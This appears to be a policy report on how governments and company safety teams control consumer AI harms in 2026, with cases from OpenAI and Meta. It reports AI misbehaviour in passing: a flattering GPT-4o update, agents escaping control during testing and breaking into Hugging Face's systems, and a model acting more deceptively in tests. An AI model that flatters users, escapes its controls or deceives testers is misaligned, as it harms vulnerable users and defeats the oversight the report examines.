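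New York passed a second law on chatbots and children in 2026. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who voted for it, said it showed the public can have a say in how AI affects them (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Meta, called the law deeply flawed. The group said companies might respond by restricting minors' access to tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and that the law's vague wording may violate the First Amendment.

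Elections give officials a reason to act, though not necessarily to write a good rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law during her re-election campaign. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, pointed out that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. For instance, the law bans flattery, but it is unclear when encouraging a child about an essay becomes flattery.

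A regulator that can set standards for what a chatbot may say can also censor it. One article of China's rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates in full, forbids both content that encourages suicide and content that goes against "socialist core values". Voters, courts and constitutional protections for speech make such censorship less likely in a democracy. The strength of the argument from accountability therefore depends on the regulator, and it is weaker for an unelected EU official than for an elected attorney general.

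### From a standard to a ban

A regulator can do a lot before it bans a product. Suppose an image generator sold in the EU lets teenagers make fake nudes from photographs of their classmates.

Regulators first set a standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the nudification ban to the AI Act, forbids a company to offer an AI system in two cases. In the first, the system is intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the second, such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that the company sees or hears about. The company can choose its methods, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse or filtering its output, but it has to show that they work.

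New York's new law is much more specific. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot may not draw on what a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. A regulator can easily check whether companies follow this rule, but it may be too broad. Read literally, it could stop a chatbot from following up on a suicidal remark a teenager made the day before.

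Regulators also demand information from companies. On the day the EU's nudification ban began to apply, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). China requires information even when regulators don't suspect a problem. A provider must file a safety assessment before it launches a companion service or adds a related feature, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The assessment covers how the provider identifies users in crisis, how long people use the service and how old they are.

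If the answers are unsatisfactory, the regulator investigates. The EU's AI Office, which enforces much of the AI Act, can inspect a company's premises and interview employees, according to the Associated Press. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* reported that James did the same in New York in September 2026. Whistleblowers matter in the formula because they raise the chance that a regulator will discover a breach.

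The regulator then issues a provisional finding that tells the company what the regulator believes it did wrong. The company can see the evidence and reply before any final decision. A company under investigation by the AI Office can also offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. A US attorney general instead files a complaint in court, where the company can contest it. Either route can take months or years.

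If the finding stands, the regulator orders the company to make specific changes. The image generator's owner might have to block uploads of real people's photographs until its filters work. New York's courts will be able to go further and order a company to delete data it collected unlawfully, along with any AI models it trained on that data, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. That could cost a company more than a fine, because it might have to train the model again.

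A fine can accompany the order. The maximum fine for breaking the nudification ban is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million.

As a last resort, regulators can take a product off the market. The AI Office can withdraw or recall an AI system, and Chinese authorities can order a provider to stop its service. China also requires app stores to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Prosecutors can sometimes remove a service too. In September 2026, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had used a court order to seize 12 websites that had shown fake pornography of 1,200 people.

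### The main rules in December 2026

No single law covers all five kinds of everyday harm. These are the main rules for consumer AI products in the EU, the UK, the United States and China:

| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can the product be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No nudification tools or seriously harmful manipulation; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | EU AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Yes, by withdrawal or recall |
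| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks they create | European Commission; national authorities for smaller services | 6% of worldwide turnover | Temporarily, through a court, in extreme cases |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services within its scope must act against illegal content and protect children | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Yes, a court can restrict access |
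| US FTC Act | No unfair or deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | About $53,000 per violation, mainly for breaking an existing order or rule | Yes, through a court or a settlement |
| US state consumer law | No deceptive practices and, in many states, no unfair ones | State attorneys general | Varies by state | Yes, through a court |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users and extra protections for minors | Injured users, through lawsuits | No overall cap; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A court can order the company to stop the breach |
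| New York, Article 47 | Companion chatbots must refer suicidal users to crisis services and give regular reminders that they are not human | State attorney general | $15,000 a day | Yes, through a court |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | No "unsafe" features, such as flattery or posing as a friend, for users under 18 | State attorney general | $25,000 per violation | Yes, through a court |
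| China's rules on human-like AI | No virtual partners for minors; no fostering of emotional dependence; help for users in crisis | Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments | 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 | Yes, by order of the authorities |

Some of these rules cover less than their names suggest. The UK's Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, deals mainly with search engines, pornography and services on which users share content. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside it. The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so these don't apply to a small companion app. Under the AI Act, the AI Office generally supervises a product if its maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model, while national authorities supervise apps that run on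 an outside company's model.

General consumer law covers more than laws about chatbots do, and the eight states relied on it against OpenAI. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, listed his state's unfair-trade law among those that already apply to AI (*Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It matters that such laws cover unfair conduct as well as deception, because a companion app can make a lonely person dependent without lying, and a law against deception alone might not cover that. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that New York's attorney general can now sue over unfair and abusive conduct too, though private citizens there still can't.

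In September 2026, California went beyond SB 243 by passing a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit.

The penalties vary widely. In the invented example, a $300 million fine helped change the company's decision. The AI Act allows a fine of that size for a banned practice if the company's turnover is above roughly $4.3 billion. Under New York's Article 48, a fine that large would require 12,000 violations at the maximum rate, which a popular chatbot could commit in a day, depending on how courts count them. New York's older Article 47 is weaker. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* puts its penalty at $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. A $30,000 fine under China's rules would be negligible for ByteDance. The company more likely closed features because the authorities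 can stop a service altogether and the Chinese government has many other ways to punish a company that displeases it.

New York is also trying to make enforcement more likely. On 17 November 2026, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in James's office. The law firm gives June 2027 as the start date for the new ban on unsafe chatbot features, but the other accounts give 1 January. According to The Legal 500, ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team to deal only with AI. In late November, James's office was still looking for lawyers to staff it.

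## The case for in-house teams required and supervised by law

New York's AI unit could hire a hundred lawyers and still know less about the next ChatGPT update than the engineers who built it. OpenAI's safety staff know much more but have only the authority the company gives them. Supporters of supervised self-regulation want to combine the company's knowledge with the state's power to punish.

Suppose the maker of a companion app wants to give its characters realistic voices. The law would require the company to study whether the voices make lonely users more dependent, and to name someone with the authority to hold back the launch. The regulator's staff could read the study, interview the person in charge and ask whether anyone had overruled them. They would not need to know in advance whether the voices are dangerous, because checking that a company did a careful study is much easier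 than doing the study themselves.

A legal duty also gives a company's safety staff more influence. If the law requires a test that nobody has run, an employee can point out that launching would be illegal, and the company's lawyers will probably take her side.

### Enforced self-regulation and the pyramid

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) under the name "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes safety rules that fit its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company then pays for its own inspectors, and government inspectors mostly check that the internal inspectors are independent and tough enough. A company that violates its approved rules is breaking the law.

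The head of the internal inspectors must also tell the regulator when management overrules them, so managers can still overrule the safety team but can't do it secretly. In April 2025 OpenAI launched its flattering update even though some of its testers were uneasy. If those testers had counted as internal inspectors and had formally objected, a regulator would have learned of the disagreement from the company rather than from users.

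Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and, if that fails, moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should stay near the bottom because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. Companies can easily ignore a regulator that can only send letters, and they know that one whose only penalty is a ban will rarely use it over one missed self-harm test. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that regulators would grow too close to the companies, so they wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator.

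In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that this kind of law, which requires companies to plan how they will manage risks, works best when companies differ a lot from one another and the regulator can't easily measure the result. The company has to identify what could go wrong, control it, monitor the controls and fix them when they fail. Food regulators take this approach when they make processors find the points at which food could become contaminated. A government can instead require a particular technology, such as an age check, or a result, such as a maximum number of harmful replies in a thousand test conversations.

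Emotional dependence fits both conditions, because a homework tutor and a romantic companion need different safeguards and there is no agreed measure of dependence. Nude images of real people fit much less well, because a regulator can test a product by trying to make some. For these images, a ban with a clear test is probably better than a duty to plan.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

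The most detailed example of supervised self-regulation at an AI company came from charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. The company wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the two attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

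During the review, after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board, warning that the safe deployment of AI would be "required and enforced by our respective offices" (quoted by the legal news service MLex). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the resulting deal, and Delaware secured largely the same commitments.

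The deal gives a central role to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board. The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model or AI system even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. This matters for ordinary users because OpenAI's thresholds for catastrophic risk would not cover a chatbot that harms people one at a time. The SSC's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee also had to consider "the impact to people's mental health".

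OpenAI also promised the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, to be set out in a separate contract. If a launch needs the committee's approval, it is delayed by default. But OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions need approval.

On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. In principle, this keeps shareholders' losses from a delay out of the decision. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a fast launch serves it. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Fortune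 (2026) quoted the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thought it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because the mission does not explicitly mention it.

The SSC's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

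The clause on teenagers is much weaker. Under it, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The clause sets no test, deadline or minimum age, so OpenAI could satisfy it with almost any measure.

The states supervise OpenAI mainly by receiving information. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations and publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It must give the state advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. For changes of control or mission, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

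Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. Confirming them still helps, because OpenAI can no longer weaken the committee without telling the state. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the agreement sets no fines. The attorneys general had the most leverage while they could object to the restructuring, and they gave up most of it when they let the deal go through.

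Charity law also reaches very few AI companies. California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it. They had no similar leverage over xAI or Character.AI, so other states that like the agreement can't simply copy it.

### The first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

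This is encouraging, but Kolter did not say which models the SSC delayed, or why. The committee dates from 2024, and in November 2025 he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, so one or both delays may have come before the agreement. It is also unclear whether either delay concerned everyday harm to users.

Two groups critical of the restructuring have published assessments of the first year. Not For Private Gain published one in September 2026, written by staff of two advocacy organisations, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The other group published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October. Both groups already had a low opinion of OpenAI, though Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had called the final deal a substantial improvement on the company's first plan.

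Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance with another eight. It suspected breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated OpenAI partially compliant with the clause on teenagers, because the company had introduced protections but experts and litigants considered them inadequate. Florida's attorney general, for example, accused OpenAI and Altman of having "put children at great risk". The eight presumptions are perhaps the most telling result, because the critics had little public information on those points.

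The SSC may not have enough staff to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Without staff of its own, the SSC has to rely on what these people and their managers choose to report. The nonprofit's board could fix this, since it makes the final decision on what resources the nonprofit needs.

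The two boards also still overlap heavily. When OpenAI added two directors in July 2026, both joined both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC, seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He can observe the company board's meetings but cannot vote. The *OpenAI Report Card* called his appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards. It also objected to directors' outside interests, such as Altman's stakes of more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. Such interests can give directors a personal reason to want a launch even when they are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits.

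In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) stressed that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour outsiders can verify. He seems well able to challenge the company's researchers. But his statement concerns the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI and doesn't discuss teenagers or emotional dependence. The SSC still needs someone with comparable expertise in those subjects.

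The annual report would make the SSC's work easier to judge. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, and seems not to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The critics want the report to explain when the SSC has delayed models, how the company defines a safety decision and what staff the committee has.

OpenAI thinks much more highly of the arrangement. In *Built to benefit everyone*, it claimed that its structure had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and credited the talks with the attorneys general for several improvements. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, welcomed people who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano was encouraged by how seriously the board and management took the risks. The company can also point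 out that it met the deadline for the second director and that nobody has shown that the SSC has lost a dispute.

### From meetings to a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California escalated from investigating OpenAI to suing it. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced the investigation in September, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and had served a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

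The case concerns the testing of powerful models, but it also shows how well the state's supervision works. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, even though the company had promised timely information for the regular meetings. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports. He also thought the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

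Bonta sued under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Press accounts mention no claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, so the state's strongest sanctions seem to come from general law, which would have applied without the agreement. California is also suing the OpenAI Foundation, which it had counted on to oversee the company. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the SSC heard about the earlier escapes. If it did not, its power to halt a release was of little use, because the models did their damage before any release.

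### Other laws that require internal controls

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the American law closest to enforced self-regulation for AI. It applies to developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so a company could fully comply even if its chatbot encouraged individual teenagers to self-harm. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted the state to approve such frameworks in advance, which SB 53 doesn't require.

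The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They must also assign responsibility for managing risks, monitoring them and independently checking the controls, much as in the three lines of defence. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. It treats harmful manipulation as a risk to manage only when the manipulation is on a large scale.

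In the UK, Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act recommend that every service the Act covers name a person who answers to its top management body for compliance. Naming someone costs little and stops managers from blaming one another, but it does not give that person any power over a launch.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposes internal programmes on companies after they break the law. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, required an independent privacy committee on the board. Only that committee, not Mark Zuckerberg, could remove the company's privacy compliance officers. Few AI safety teams have such protection, and a similar order could provide it. But a required programme can still fail. Facebook already had to run one under a 2012 order, which the FTC concluded the company had violated.

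American toy law addresses pressure from management most directly. After large recalls of toys with lead paint in 2007, Congress required makers of children's products to have them tested by laboratories that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. A manufacturer can use its own laboratory for these tests only if the Commission finds that this protects children at least as well as using an independent one. The in-house laboratory must have procedures that shield its results from the manufacturer's influence. It must tell the Commission immediately if the manufacturer tries to hide or influence a result, and its staff must be able to report such pressure confidentially.

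An AI company's safety team could work under the same conditions. If a product manager asked the team to rerun a self-harm test until the model passed, the team would have to tell the regulator that day. But a laboratory measures lead against a fixed limit, and no such limit exists for flattery, so a team shielded from pressure could still choose a poor test. Shielding can also fail in practice, as the history of Boeing's in-house safety inspectors suggests.

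### Punishing broken promises

The main objection to supervised self-regulation is that a company punished for breaking its own promises may promise less. Suppose a law with SB 53's penalties covered companion apps. A company that promised ten tests with long conversations and ran nine would owe up to $1 million, while a rival that promised three and ran all three would owe nothing. The first company would then have a reason to promise only three tests the next year.

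OpenAI may already have done something similar. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework remained in force as company policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the newer one narrower:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
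| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Judging dangers and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group is responsible | The group has no such assigned role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Penalty under SB 53 for breaking it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

The comparison comes from critics, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote less because of the penalties. A company might reasonably keep a legal document short and put its ambitions elsewhere. OpenAI also kept using the older framework. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI designated a model as having critical cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework for the first time, and required stronger safeguards. It therefore did more than it had legally promised. But a future chief executive could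 drop the commitments missing from the newer document without breaking SB 53.

Purely voluntary promises have their own problems. By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework for 17 months, although it had said it would review the document at least once a year. The framework did not mention the SSC's power to halt releases or describe safeguards for models with critical capabilities, which OpenAI was working out for Astra as it went along. Voluntary promises also carry legal risk. Bonta's suit calls OpenAI's public statements about safety deceptive, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to trim voluntary promises too.

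Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, which at least makes any weakening public. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator would go further and reject a weak plan before it took effect. The simplest answer is a legal minimum. If every companion app had to run at least eight tests with long conversations, the company that promised three would be breaking the law, and the one that promised ten would have less reason to cut back, though it might still cut to eight. A regulator could discourage that by rewarding stronger plans with less frequent inspections.

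A legal minimum also protects careful companies from careless rivals, which may be why OpenAI now supports one. After the Hugging Face breach, the company asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In an essay on 30 November 2026, covered in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it proposed shared standards requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Both proposals concern the most powerful models. A minimum for companion apps would need different tests and a regulator who understood them well enough to notice when a company had chosen easy ones.

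## Do in-house safety teams prevail when safety costs money?

A safety team is not much use if it prevails only when safety costs the company nothing. In five cases, the public knows a fair amount about who objected to a product, what power they had and what the company did. The company shipped the product in three cases and held it back in two. Four of the five cases come from OpenAI, whose staff have often talked to reporters, so the cases are a poor guide to companies whose staff don't.

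### The update that users liked

The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025 could advise against the launch but not stop it. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled staff who had correctly identified the problem, which is a worse mistake than overruling a vague concern.

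Money influenced the decision through the measures OpenAI used. The company had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the share who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. The new version did well on it, but OpenAI's own research gives reason to doubt that heavy use means the product is good for people. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team from MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more.

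OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but the company withdrew it only after the public complained. It then promised to let behaviour problems block launches. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

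The safer model had a commercial cost, because some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Sam Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. The memo shows that safety staff had to defend their gains within about two months of winning them, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave up on safety, since a company can attract users without flattering them.

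### Testing to a deadline

A deadline can weaken a safety team without anyone overruling it. The best-known example is the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Three people told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

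GPT-4o was the first big model to go through the safety tests in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. The testing team squeezed them into a single week despite complaints from employees, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results.

OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing had been squeezed and that the team had afterwards said, "Let's not do it again." He had anticipated the problem, and in April he agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.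 OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

The fallback was a sensible precaution, because a bad test result could have changed which model the public got. But a version of GPT-4o would still have launched on schedule, and the plan protected users only if a week was long enough to find a problem. Both sides agree that the testers had one week and that it was tight, but they disagree about whether it was enough. The lack of any known disaster doesn't settle that question, because OpenAI's employees expected the model to pass anyway.

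These tests were for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons, so another month of them would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager. The episode still matters for ordinary users because a fixed launch date can shorten any test, including one for self-harm. Two former employees thought the pressure was part of a pattern. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates.

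### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta released AI companions in early 2024, and senior safety staff put their objections in writing. That January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that sexual conversation would become teenagers' main use for them.

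Internal Meta messages became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, says one employee relayed that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. But notes of a February 2024 meeting recorded that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI division had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

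Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The company pointed out that even these messages show him ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. On that reading, the safety staff lost the argument over parental controls but won an important one over explicit chatbots. Yet the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included sexualised under-age characters, so that win did not reliably change the product.

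In August 2025 Reuters revealed a second failure at Meta, whose internal reviewers had approved standards that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes the standards, a document of more than 200 pages. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were an error that contradicted its policies.

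Perhaps they were serious errors that several departments approved, possibly because few people read 200 pages closely. Otherwise, the reviewers knew what they were allowing. Either way, requiring someone in safety or ethics to sign off would not have helped, because someone already had.

Senator Ed Markey had also warned Meta about minors and chatbots in 2023, and after the Reuters report he again urged the company to keep minors off the product. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it could build a new version, a stricter measure than the parental controls its staff had asked for almost two years earlier. By then the company had faced damaging press reports and a backlash in Congress, and the New Mexico trial was due to begin the next month. Those pressures seem more likely to explain the decision than Meta coming to accept Sinha's arguments.

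The trial dealt with Meta's social media platforms. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found them harmful to children's mental health and imposed a $375 million penalty. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $375 million every 16 hours.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

Almost everyone OpenAI consulted opposed its plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced the plan on X in October 2025 without warning his staff. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts, including psychologists and psychiatrists. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) makes clear that the members only advise: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

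The council unanimously opposed the plan when they discussed it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. Members argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns.

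Keeping children out was a serious technical problem. OpenAI relied on software that estimates a user's age, and at times it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could have let in about 12 million. Letting in fewer than 100,000 would have required an error rate below 0.1%. Stricter software would probably have mistaken more adults, the intended customers, for children.

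When OpenAI's engineers used training data with sexual content, the model sometimes produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Employees worried about compulsive use and users drifting towards more extreme material, and some couldn't see how the product served OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

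OpenAI originally planned to launch Adult Mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the feature indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that staff had discussed scrapping it.

The timing suggests that the advisers did not decide the matter alone. OpenAI knew their arguments in January and kept going. By March it had failed to solve the technical problems, investors were uneasy, and the company was cutting other consumer projects, including its video app Sora. That same week, a document for investors listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection might have been decisive, which seems plausible. But a phrase like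 "sexy suicide coach" makes a reputational risk easy to imagine, so the advisers may have influenced the investors.

### The model that missed its launch

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that its safety staff can stop a valuable product. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI did not say who had made it or whether anyone argued for launching.

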